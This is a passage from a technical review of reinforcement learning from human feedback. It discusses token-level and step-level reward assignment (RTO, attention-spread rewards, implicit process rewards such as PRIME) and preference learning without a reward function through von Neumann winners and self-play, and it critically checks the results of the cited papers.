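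In the last row, Zhong and colleagues subtracted the DPO model's total at the last token, so that each response's total again came from the reward model alone. This potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, yet it did about as well as RTO. They conclude that the DPO rewards help mainly by making training easier rather than by changing the objective. They also saw little benefit from more than one pass over the data, so PPO may not catch up with more training. Even so, the improvement is over the policy PPO finds, not over the best policy for the original reward.

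The comparison with ordinary PPO is less controlled because the methods used models of different sizes. PPO used a reward model and a critic with 8 billion parameters each, while RTO used an 8-billion-parameter DPO model plus a reward model and a critic with 1 billion each. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the two methods use comparable computation in total, but the experiment didn't hold computation equal. In a smaller experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred RTO's summaries to PPO's in 67% of 100 cases and to DPO's in 61%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

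### Spreading a score by attention

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take the division from the reward model itself. While it computes a score, its attention weights determine how strongly each token contributes to its internal summary of the text. They average the last layer's weights over its parallel attention units, rescale them to add up to 1 over the response, and give token t the reward

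β·α_t·r,

where α_t is the token's weight and r is the response's score. The remaining (1 − β)·r goes to the last token, so the total is always r. The reward model has already calculated the weights, so the method costs almost nothing extra.

Chan and colleagues kept the total reward and all PPO settings the same and changed only how the reward was divided among tokens. They also tried dividing it evenly, which requires no knowledge of which tokens matter.

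| Task and model | Score at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA (7 billion parameters) | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

*Average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.*

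The reward models for summaries and dialogue learned from comparisons, while the one for film reviews learned from positive and negative labels. An average over all of training reflects both speed and final quality, but the gain in speed on film reviews is clear. With attention weights, the model reached ordinary PPO's highest reward in fewer than half as many steps.

In dialogue, spreading the score evenly across tokens produced 86% of the improvement. The shrinking influence of late surprises on earlier tokens can explain this. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, that influence fell by 5% per token. With a critic that has learned nothing yet, a token in the middle of a 200-token response would be credited with about 10% of an evenly spread score, but only 0.6% of a score given at the end. Much of the benefit can therefore come from earlier feedback, even if it doesn't show which tokens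 were good.

Chan and colleagues prove that their method doesn't change the best policy, so they don't expect it to improve the final model much. Still, an automated judge preferred the attention-trained dialogue model to the ordinary one 69% of the time. Chan and colleagues suggest that the critic learned faster and so guided training better. They did not search extensively for good settings, and more tuning might let ordinary PPO catch up. They describe the dialogue task as a proof of concept.

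Their proof also has a gap because it treats the score and the attention weights as fixed while the model chooses a token, though both depend on that choice. Suppose one possible last token gives the response a score of 2 and receives 20% of the attention, while another gives a score of 1 and receives 60%. With β = 1, the last token earns 0.4 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. PPO credits a token only with rewards that arrive from then on, so it would favour the worse response. With β = ½, the last token would earn 1.2 or 0.8, and PPO would favour the better one. RTO avoids this because its log-ratios depend only on the text up to that token.

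Attention weights are also never negative. If "It is 54" has a negative score, then "It" and "is" each receive part of that negative score along with "54". *SCAR* (2025) calls attention a heuristic proxy for importance and uses Shapley values instead. A Shapley value is the change in score from adding one piece of text, averaged over all the orders in which the pieces could be added. It can be negative, but calculating it requires scores for many incomplete versions of the response.

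### Rewards for short segments

A token such as "cod" or "ce" has little meaning before the rest of the word appears. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, therefore assign rewards to short phrases. They start a new segment wherever the reference model is very uncertain about the next token, since the middle of a phrase is usually easier to predict than its beginning. The reward model rates each segment, and its score for a response with T segments is the average

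e = (1/T)·Σ r(s_t, a_t).

The reward model learns from ordinary comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model to make the preferred response's average segment reward higher than the other's. PPO training then splits each segment's reward equally among its tokens.

The reward model is trained on average segment rewards, but PPO maximizes their sum, so the two can rank responses differently. Two segments worth 1 each have a higher average than five worth 0.5 each, but a lower sum (2 against 2.5). Yin and colleagues normalize each reward by subtracting the typical reward at its position in the response and dividing by the typical spread. If the typical reward is 0.75 and the spread is 1 at every position, the sums become +0.5 and −1.25, which matches the order of the averages. Normalizing doesn't always fix the order, though. If the five segments were worth 0.9 each, the longer response would have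 the higher normalized sum (0.75 against 0.5) despite its lower average.

Yin and colleagues report that these rewards led to higher scores than both whole-response and token-level rewards on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. All three benchmarks measure the final model, so the results don't show whether using segments reduced the number of comparisons needed.

### Step rewards from correctness checks

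For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the final answer and label each response 1 or 0. This label is a numeric score for the whole trajectory, not a comparison. These tasks therefore provide evidence about the loss of per-step feedback, but little about replacing numbers with preferences.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train a model so that

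σ(β·log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)))

predicts whether response y is correct. The reward for a reasoning step is the part of the log-ratio that comes from that step's tokens. They also train versions with DPO and related methods, pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones.

They prove that the sum of the step rewards so far equals β·log E[exp(r/β)], where r is the response's total reward and the average covers all the ways the reference model could complete the text. This is an exponential average, although they call it an exact expectation. It lies between the ordinary average and the maximum, and with their β of 0.05 it is close to the maximum. Suppose correct solutions were worth 1 more than wrong ones, and a step reduced the reference model's chance of success from 50% to 1%. The ordinary average would fall by 0.49, but the exponential average by only about 0.20. A serious mistake may therefore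 get a mild penalty if the reference model could still occasionally recover from it.

Yuan and colleagues trained the reward model on 33,000 mathematics problems, with eight solutions to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then had three language models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and used the reward model to select the solution whose lowest step reward was highest. They did not use the step rewards for reinforcement learning.

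| How the solution was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A single solution, without any choice | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own probabilities, without further training | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on automatic step labels | 47.8% |
| Implied step rewards, trained on correctness | 48.4% |
| Implied step rewards, trained with DPO on pairs | 50.4% |

Math-Shepherd labels a step by completing the solution several times from that point and checking the answers. These extra solutions made data collection and training take about 39 times as much computation as the version trained directly on correctness, which was no less accurate. But an existing model's probabilities already provided more than half of the improvement over a single solution. Scoring with the implied rewards also requires a reference model, which increased the total running time by 10% to 50%, although Yuan and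 colleagues could often drop it with little loss.

Although the DPO model was good at scoring solutions, it solved only 25.8% of the problems itself, compared with 45.2% for the model it started from. In theory, a trained model is the best policy for the rewards that its log-ratios imply. Since training made the DPO model's solutions worse, those rewards must be high for many bad responses that were rare in the training data.

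*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) applies the method to reinforcement learning and calls it PRIME. The policy, which is the language model being trained, writes several solutions per problem, and a checker labels their answers for correctness. PRIME uses these labels to update the implied reward model, then trains the policy on both the labels and the reward model's token rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME judges each solution relative to the others for the same problem. Because the reward model keeps learning from new solutions, it can correct errors in its rewards that the policy has begun to exploit.

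Reinforcement learning with PRIME improved average results by 15.1% over the fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base it started from. Some of that gain may have come from correctness labels alone, without token rewards. PRIME's final model also beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token rewards either. According to the model card, *Eurus 2 7B PRIME*, the two models used different reward models and different amounts of data. PRIME used 230,000 fine-tuning examples and sampled about 600,000 solutions during reinforcement learning, while Qwen used 2.5 million examples and sampled about 2.1 million solutions.

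*ScalePRM* (2025) later reports similar averages on six mathematics tests for PRIME (43.6%) and its own method (44.1%), which uses an explicit step-by-step reward model. Two of these tests have only 30 problems each, so PRIME would close the gap by solving one more problem on either.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) goes back to learning from comparisons, partly because PRIME handles only success-or-failure outcomes. It compares whole trajectories of an agent and uses the policy from the previous update as the reference model. As with DPO, when the environment responds randomly, the log-ratios can reflect luck as well as good decisions.

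### Do the rewards identify the right steps?

A reward model that can choose among solutions may still be poor at finding the mistake in a flawed one. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested both abilities. A reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels reached 64.3% accuracy when choosing among eight solutions, almost the same as the 64.9% of a model trained on human step labels. But on ProcessBench, a benchmark of step errors, it located the error in only 46.4% of flawed solutions to school-level problems and 4.0% of those to the hardest problems. It recognized about 95% of correct solutions, so it mostly failed by overlooking errors. *AURORA* (2025) notes that ProcessBench uses human labels.

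The accuracy figures from Yuan and colleagues therefore don't show that the implied rewards fall on the right steps, and neither does the single job-offer example from Rafailov and colleagues.

In *AutoPSV*, Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024) compared recovered step signals with verified errors. They used the correctness of final answers to train a model to predict, after each step, whether the solution would succeed. If the model's confidence fell by at least half from one step to the next, they marked the new step as wrong. To check these marks, they looked for equations whose two sides didn't match. The method found 90% of these errors, and 85% of its marks were correct. When they required a fall of at least 90%, it found 80% of the errors, and 94% of its marks were correct.

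The agreement is good, but arithmetic slips are the easiest errors to verify, and an argument can be faulty even when all its equations are true. The signal also came from a predictor of success, not from log-ratios, so the result doesn't directly apply to RTO or PRIME.

Yuan and colleagues then added Math-Shepherd's step labels in a second round of training to see whether they would improve the implied rewards. Accuracy was 50.1% with the labels and 50.4% without them. (The paper prints slightly lower averages, which don't match its individual scores.) Yuan and colleagues caution that the labels were noisy and that they may not have used them in the best way.

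Newer results support that caution. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) trained reward models on 128,000 examples with automatic step labels of the same kind. When the models chose among eight solutions, average accuracy was 71.5% with standard training and 75.9% with training that accounted for label errors. Math-Shepherd is therefore a weak baseline, and matching it doesn't show that step labels add nothing.

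### When one reward per response may be enough

The title of *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) raises a more basic objection to log-ratios. One possible weakness comes from the formula, which is a sum over particular tokens. An ordinary reward model computes a score from its summary of the whole text, so it can rate "It is 56" and "The answer is 56" alike. With a log-ratio, if training makes "It" more likely as the first token, other first tokens must become less likely on average, and "The answer is 56" may get a lower implied reward even when it is correct.

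Shaping is one reply to this objection. In the last row of Zhong and colleagues' table, a separate reward model determines the total reward, so errors in the log-ratios can't change which policy is best. The errors could still slow training or lead PPO to a worse final policy, but in that experiment using the log-ratios helped.

Another objection is that token rewards may repair a weakness of PPO that simpler algorithms don't have. Li and colleagues (2023) and Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), both cited by Zhong and colleagues, argue that PPO fits this task poorly because the reward covers the whole response and transitions are deterministic. They prefer methods based on REINFORCE, an older algorithm. A simple version treats the response as one action and applies the difference between the final reward and the expected reward to every token at full strength, so the signal doesn't weaken for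 earlier tokens. But it also penalizes correct tokens for wrong ones, which makes the signal noisier. Zhong and colleagues' main results include no such method, so they can't show whether RTO would still have an advantage.

Training on outcomes may also teach a model to judge steps by itself. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that work on Self-PRM found language models can develop this ability during reinforcement learning. If so, separate step rewards would become less useful as training continues.

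Inaccurate step rewards can even do harm, because a policy that maximizes their sum can collect reward from steps that the reward model overrates. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes a remedy called PURE, which gives a solution the reward of its worst step instead of the sum, so adding more overrated steps brings no benefit. This rule suits mathematics, where one error can ruin a solution, but it drops the assumption that rewards add up, which the derivation of the log-ratio requires.

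### Less data, or better use of the same data?

Only Zhong and colleagues report a reduction in the data needed for training on preferences. In their experiment, RTO matched PPO's performance with about one eighth of the data and kept improving after PPO had levelled off. But the reinforcement learning stage uses only prompts, and by then the DPO model and the reward model have already learned from the comparisons. If the experiment reduced only the number of prompts, RTO needed fewer generated responses and less computing time, but just as many human comparisons.

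The RTO paper presents the result as support for its proposition about token rewards, but that proposition assumes exact rewards for every token, which RTO doesn't have. Calculating token rewards from comparisons can't add information about what people prefer, but it can combine the comparisons with what the language model has already learned about text, in a form that PPO can use more easily.

When PPO improves after the timing of its rewards changes, it must have been using its data inefficiently before. The improvement doesn't show how much data the best algorithm would need, so it neither supports nor contradicts lower bounds such as the H⁴/ε² trajectories for learning from one noisy score. Training one language model on one dataset may also be far easier than the hard problems used to prove those bounds.

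Measuring how much the lack of step labels hurts performance would require an experiment that supplies them. *SCAR* cites one in which people rated individual spans of text, and the resulting models did better than those trained on whole-response rewards. Rating spans takes more work than rating whole responses, so a fair test would give both groups of annotators the same amount of time.

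## Preferences that no reward explains

Nearly every method so far, from P2R to token rewards, assumes that the judge's answers come from a reward function, but for some preferences no such function exists.

Suppose the parcel robot can make a fast, a quiet or a careful delivery, and the judge is a household of three people. Each has a consistent order of preference:

- Ana: fast, quiet, careful
- Ben: quiet, careful, fast
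- Cleo: careful, fast, quiet

For each comparison, the robot asks one of the three people at random. Fast beats quiet two times in three, because Ana and Cleo prefer it. Quiet beats careful just as often, and so does careful against fast. A reward function would have to put fast above quiet, quiet above careful and careful above fast, which is impossible with any three numbers. Changing the link function doesn't help, because the option with the higher reward wins more than half the time under every increasing link function.

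Whichever delivery the robot settles on, another one beats it. But the robot can also choose at random. If it makes the three deliveries with probabilities f, q and c, its chance of winning exceeds ½ by

(c − q)/6 against fast, (f − c)/6 against quiet and (q − f)/6 against careful.

These are all nonnegative only if c ≥ q ≥ f ≥ c, so the three probabilities must be equal, at one third each. This random choice is the von Neumann winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

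*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) shows that every set of preferences has a von Neumann winner, which is a random strategy for picking options that wins at least half the time against any other strategy. The paper treats a comparison as a game in which two players each pick an option and the judge decides who wins. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a random strategy with the best possible guarantee, and because both players have the same options, that guarantee is to win at least half the time. If one option beats all the others, always choosing it is the only von Neumann winner.

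### What a fitted reward does with a cycle

The von Neumann winner's probabilities are unequal when some preferences in the cycle are stronger than others. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which A beats B 70% of the time, B always beats C, and C always beats A. The von Neumann winner assigns probability 5/12 to each of A and B, and 1/6 to C.

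They prove that neither standard reward learning nor DPO finds this policy. If the data contain each pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit gives B a reward of about 0.42, C a reward of 0 and A a reward of −0.42. A learner that maximizes this reward always picks B and loses to A 70% of the time. A penalty for moving away from a uniform reference model makes the choice more random, but A still gets the smallest share. (Their proof gives A and C equal rewards, which a fit wouldn't do, but the conclusion holds.)

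The fitted reward also depends on which options are on the list. If someone adds an exact copy of A, C gains an opponent it always beats and B gains one it usually loses to. If all pairs are still compared equally often, C now gets the highest reward. The von Neumann winner just splits A's share between the two copies. Dudík and colleagues consider this property important because a large class of policies may contain many that behave identically.

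### Where cycles come from

Wang and colleagues cite experiments that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969 as evidence that one person's preferences can be cyclic. Tversky offered people gambles in which a slightly larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. Some people chose the larger prize when two gambles were similar, but the better chance when the gambles were far apart. Repeatedly choosing the larger prize between similar gambles therefore led them to a gamble they liked less than their first. Tversky selected participants who had already shown this tendency, so his results don't show how common it is.

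One cyclic set of answers isn't enough to show that a judge's preferences are cyclic, because random errors can produce it. If a judge finds three options equally good and tosses a coin for each of the three comparisons, the answers form a cycle a quarter of the time. The cycle has to persist in the win rates when the judge repeats the same comparisons many times. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites more recent evidence of cycles in human choices from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), as well as cycles in strategic games.

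Pooling is a simpler explanation because it doesn't require anyone to be inconsistent. Each person in the household has a clear order, and only their combined answers are cyclic. The combined answers can also be cyclic when people make Bradley–Terry errors. If Ana, Ben and Cleo each assign rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to their first, second and third choices, each delivery beats the next in the cycle 52.7% of the time, even though all three have the same average reward of 1. This happens because the logistic curve underweights strong preferences. With a linear link, the deliveries would tie.

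Random outcomes can create cycles between policies even if one reward function explains every comparison of trajectories. Suppose three policies produce the following total rewards, each with probability one third:

| Policy | Possible totals | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4 or 9 | 5 |
| Y | 1, 6 or 8 | 5 |
| Z | 3, 5 or 7 | 5 |

If the judge never errs, X beats Y in five of the nine possible pairings, Y beats Z in five, and Z beats X in five. The preferences between policies therefore form a cycle, even though the trajectories have a consistent order.

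### Two copies of the environment

Wang and colleagues turn the problem of finding a von Neumann winner over several steps into a game between two reinforcement learners. Each player acts in its own independent copy of the environment. At the end, the first player receives the probability that the judge prefers its trajectory, written M[τ, τ′], and the second player receives 1 − M[τ, τ′].

A player's actions may depend on the history of its own copy but not on the opponent's. Otherwise, a player could wait until the opponent had committed to a fast delivery and then make a careful one. Such a strategy would win the game, but the robot couldn't use it as a policy, because the real environment has no opponent to watch. With this restriction, an equilibrium strategy for either player is a von Neumann winner of the original problem.

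The duality gap measures how far a policy is from this goal. When both players use the same policy, the gap is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win probability exceeds ½. A gap of 0.1 means no opponent wins more than 55% of the time. In the household, a robot that always delivers fast has a gap of one third.

### Judging only the final state

The game is easiest to solve if the judge looks only at the final state, for example at how clean a kitchen is after a robot has worked in it. In that case, each player runs an algorithm for adversarial Markov decision processes, in which rewards may change from one episode to the next. After each pair of episodes, the judge compares the two final states. The winner's algorithm gets a reward of 1 for the last step and the loser's gets 0.

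For one player, the value of reaching a given final state is its chance of beating whatever the opponent currently produces. This value changes as the opponent learns, which could mislead an algorithm designed for fixed rewards, as could happen in Sparring. But the reward comes from a known step and state, so the comparison doesn't create the credit assignment problem that a trajectory score does.

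If both players have low regret, neither could have won much more often against the opponent's past policies by using a different fixed policy. Their win rates add up to 1, so a policy that picks one of a player's past policies at random for each episode must be close to unbeatable. By Theorem 12, if the regret over K episodes is at most βK^(1−c), a gap of ε takes

K = (4β/ε)^(1/c)

rounds, each with one comparison. For small tables of states, an existing adversarial algorithm gives a bound of order S²AH³/ε². With 20 states, 5 actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, this is 200 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound for learning from per-step rewards, H³SA/ε², gives 10 million, although its ε refers to total reward rather than win probability. The new bound contains no constant for the flatness of the link function, since the learner never converts win rates into rewards.

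For linear problems, Wang and colleagues obtain a bound of order d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷ on the number of episodes, so halving the gap ε multiplies the bound by 128. The seventh power comes from the K^(6/7) regret of the algorithm they use in the reduction. With the same reduction, an algorithm with √K regret would lower the dependence to 1/ε², so this bound isn't evidence that cyclic preferences are hard to learn.

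The result formally covers language models too, because their final state is the whole text, but the tabular bound would then grow with the square of the number of possible texts. Diffusion models turn noise into an image over many steps, and people compare the finished images. For these models, *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) also assumes that only the final state matters to people.

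### When the whole trajectory matters

If the judge's answer can depend on anything in the two trajectories, Wang and colleagues use a version of OMLE, the optimistic algorithm they combined with P2R for trajectory scores. It keeps all models of the environment and all preference functions that fit the data well. By Theorem 13, with one exploration policy per round, it finds an ε-approximate von Neumann winner after about

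(d_P·log|P| + d_M·log|M|)/ε²

episodes. Here d_P measures how hard the transitions are to learn, d_M is the eluder dimension of the preference functions, and |P| and |M| are the numbers of candidates.

The second term can be very large without further assumptions. With ten steps and two actions at each, there are 1,024 trajectories and 523,776 pairs. Ten numbers determine every comparison if rewards add up over the steps, but arbitrary preferences can require a separate probability for each pair. A learner that does not assume a reward function therefore needs some other structure, such as preferences that are linear in a few features of the two trajectories.

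The theorem limits the number of episodes but not the computing time. In each round, the algorithm must search the remaining models and solve a game between policies that may depend on the whole history. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible histories before the last action. Wang and colleagues claim efficient computation for general preferences only when the judge looks at final states and the problem is tabular or linear.

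Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, earlier gave an algorithm for general preferences over trajectories. It estimates transitions and preferences by regression, keeps the policies that could still be nearly optimal, and runs the pair it is most uncertain about. Its regret grows as √K, with factors polynomial in the number of steps and the complexity of the models. Wang and colleagues point out that this algorithm is also computationally inefficient in general, even for small tabular problems.

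Chen, Zhong and colleagues assume that some policy, the von Neumann winner, wins at least half the time against every other. Such a policy always exists if it may be random, even when preferences form a cycle. Their definition of regret is a bigger problem. For each policy the learner runs, it takes the probability that the von Neumann winner would beat that policy, subtracts ½, and adds up the results. In the household, the von Neumann winner ties with all three deliveries, so a robot that always delivers fast would have zero regret, even though the careful delivery beats the fast one two times in three.

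Dudík and colleagues avoid this by comparing the learner with the policy that would have won most often against the learner's own choices. For single-step decisions with K options, N candidate policies and T rounds, they run two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other, as in Sparring, and get regret of order √(KT·log N). This matches the optimal rate for learning from numeric rewards.

| Setting | Order of rounds for a gap of ε |
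|---|---|
| One step, K options, N policies | K·log N/ε² |
| Final states, small table | S²AH³/ε² |
| Final states, linear | d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷ |
| Whole trajectories | (d_P·log\|P\| + d_M·log\|M\|)/ε² |

*Upper bounds from Dudík and colleagues (first row) and Wang and colleagues, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.*

The one-step algorithm needs time and memory proportional to N, which is impractical for large classes. Dudík and colleagues therefore also give methods that repeatedly call an ordinary classification algorithm. These methods can handle huge classes, but they need about K²·log N/ε² rounds of random exploration, and their regret grows as T^(2/3).

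### A single learner playing against itself

Wang and colleagues ask whether the search for a von Neumann winner reduces to a standard single-player problem. SPO, the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues, comes close to such a reduction. It uses one learner and gives each trajectory a reward equal to its win rate against the learner's current policy.

The second player is unnecessary because the game is symmetric. If two copies of a learner start with the same policy, they face the same problem and make the same update, so they stay identical. By Theorem 2.3, if a single learner has regret Reg(T) after T updates, the average of its policies is a von Neumann winner to within 2·Reg(T)/T.

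SPO removes one of the two players, but the rewards still change after every update because the learner is its own opponent. The problem is therefore not standard reinforcement learning, and the learner needs an algorithm that can handle changing rewards, as the two players did.

No single problem with a fixed reward could produce this result. With fixed rewards, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but in the household every deterministic policy loses to another. A fixed reward could make all three deliveries equally good, but then a learner would have no reason to choose each a third of the time.

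Solving a series of standard problems, each against the latest policy, doesn't work either. In the uneven cycle of A, B and C, the best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. The learner would cycle through the options forever, using each equally often, and B beats that mixture 60% of the time. SPO's learner instead changes its policy a little at a time. One of the exploration-based methods of Dudík and colleagues suggests another way, which is to solve a series of fixed problems against the whole history of opponents, with some random noise added.

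For problems with H steps and A actions, SPO guarantees a gap of at most 8H·√((log A)/T) after T updates, with win rates rescaled from −1 to 1. With ten steps and five actions, it takes about 260,000 updates to ensure that no opponent wins more than 55% of the time. This version needs the exact average win rate for every action after every history, so the number of updates doesn't equal the number of episodes or human answers required. Swamy and colleagues also prove a guarantee from single comparisons, but only for a finite set of policies.

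The SPO experiments used simulated judges. In a problem with three options and three groups of judges, SPO nearly reached the von Neumann winner, while a learner with a reward model usually settled on one option. In another test, the judges had cyclic preferences about the direction in which a four-legged robot ended up. The robot's policy kept moving around a circle during training, and only its average over time covered all directions. When the judges followed an ordinary reward but made random errors, SPO did about as well as reward learning on some tasks and noticeably worse on others, probably because a fitted reward averages out the errors.

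### Making the current policy settle down

Developers want to use the final model, not the average of thousands of earlier ones. To make this possible, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) adds the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalized game has a single equilibrium, and the algorithm's latest policy approaches it. At each update, the model plays against a mixture of itself and the reference model, which dampens the circling.

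The distance to the equilibrium, measured by KL divergence, is provably at most 8/(τ²(t + 1)) at update t, where τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ = 0.1, reaching a distance of 0.01 takes up to 80,000 updates. A weaker penalty changes the original goal less but increases the number of updates needed to guarantee a given distance. The proof assumes that each update uses the exact preference probabilities, which a learner normally doesn't know.

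Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, learn the probabilities from a fixed dataset or from new comparisons they collect. They defend the penalty on practical grounds, since a learned preference model is accurate only for responses similar to its training data. Their theory assumes a procedure that computes the equilibrium exactly for any preference model.

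Recent work has focused on this computation. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) solves a series of penalized games, using an earlier solution as the reference for the next. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that the latest policy also converges under a different update rule. If the preferences satisfy a certain condition, the error shrinks by a constant factor at each update, which is much faster than the 1/t rate of Munos and colleagues. However, the paper notes that sampling exactly from the mixtures these methods use is difficult in practice. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which optimization is harder but can cover preferences that Bradley–Terry can't represent.

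*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* instead uses a sequential game, in which one policy commits to a response and the other answers after seeing it. In the household, the second policy could always pick the delivery that beats the first policy's choice and win two thirds of the time. This suits a system that can revise a first draft, but a robot that must act without seeing an alternative can't use it.

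### The data must include the opponents

In offline learning from rewards, a pessimistic learner can often succeed if its dataset covers the best policy well. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove that covering the equilibrium strategies isn't enough for games. The dataset must also cover what happens when either player keeps its equilibrium strategy and the other deviates in any way. They call this condition unilateral concentration, and show that it is sufficient and that no weaker coverage condition would be.

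Their proof uses a game in which the first player wants a high number and the second a low one:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The dataset includes every entry except the one for a₂ and b₁. If the missing entry is 0, the equilibrium is a₁ and b₁, and if it is 1, the equilibrium is a₂ and b₂. The equilibrium pair appears in the data in both cases, but the learner can't tell which pair it is. Whatever the learner chooses, its gap is at least 0.25 in one of the two games.

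Cui and Du study general zero-sum games with numeric rewards, where players see each other's moves, so their algorithm doesn't directly solve the game with two separate copies. But preferences create the same need for data. Suppose a dataset shows that A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, but never compares A with C. If A also beats C, A is the von Neumann winner. If C beats A 75% of the time, the von Neumann winner is a random choice among the three with equal probability. A learner that guesses A could lose to C 75% of the time, and one that guesses the random choice could lose to A two-thirds of the time.

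A Bradley–Terry learner, however, would add the two reward differences and predict that A beats C 90% of the time. The reward assumption supplies information that is missing from the data. In the earlier problem with 1,024 trajectories, comparing ten well-chosen pairs is enough to rank them all if rewards add up over the steps. Without any assumption about preferences, showing that one trajectory is unbeaten requires comparing it with all 1,023 others.

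### Winning more often or earning more

Even when a reward function does explain every comparison, a von Neumann winner may not maximize it. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0, while a gamble gives +2 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gamble beats the safe action with probability

0.6·σ(2) + 0.4·σ(−10) ≈ 0.53,

so the von Neumann winner always gambles. Its expected reward is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 10, the gamble would still win 53% of the time.

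Wang and colleagues state that the two goals coincide when transitions are deterministic. Swamy and colleagues leave out this condition, but the gamble shows that the goals can differ without it. The goals also coincide when the link function is linear, because the average win probability then depends only on the average reward.

The result can also depend on what counts as one episode. If the judge compared the total reward of ten gambles with that of ten safe actions, the gambles would win only about 5% of the time, since two losses are enough to make their total negative. A von Neumann winner for single episodes may therefore be a poor choice for someone who will use it over many episodes.

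The strongest argument for the von Neumann winner is that it is well defined for any preferences, whereas expected reward is meaningless if no reward exists. Wang and colleagues add a result from social choice theory, the study of how groups should make decisions. The von Neumann winner is the only solution that satisfies two consistency requirements. The first is that if two groups separately make the same choice, the combined group also makes it. The second concerns sets of similar options, including exact copies.

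Swamy and colleagues also argue that randomizing avoids leaving a large part of the population consistently unhappy. This is true in the household, where everyone gets their first choice a third of the time. But if 51% of people prefer A to B and 49% prefer B to A, the von Neumann winner always picks A, however strongly the 49% prefer B. It protects minorities only when the majority preferences form a cycle.

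Randomization also has a drawback, since a chatbot might give different answers to the same question on different days. To check whether these drawbacks are worth accepting, language model developers can fit both a reward model and a general preference model to the same comparisons and see which better predicts the outcomes of new comparisons. If the general model does no better, the data give little reason to replace the reward function.
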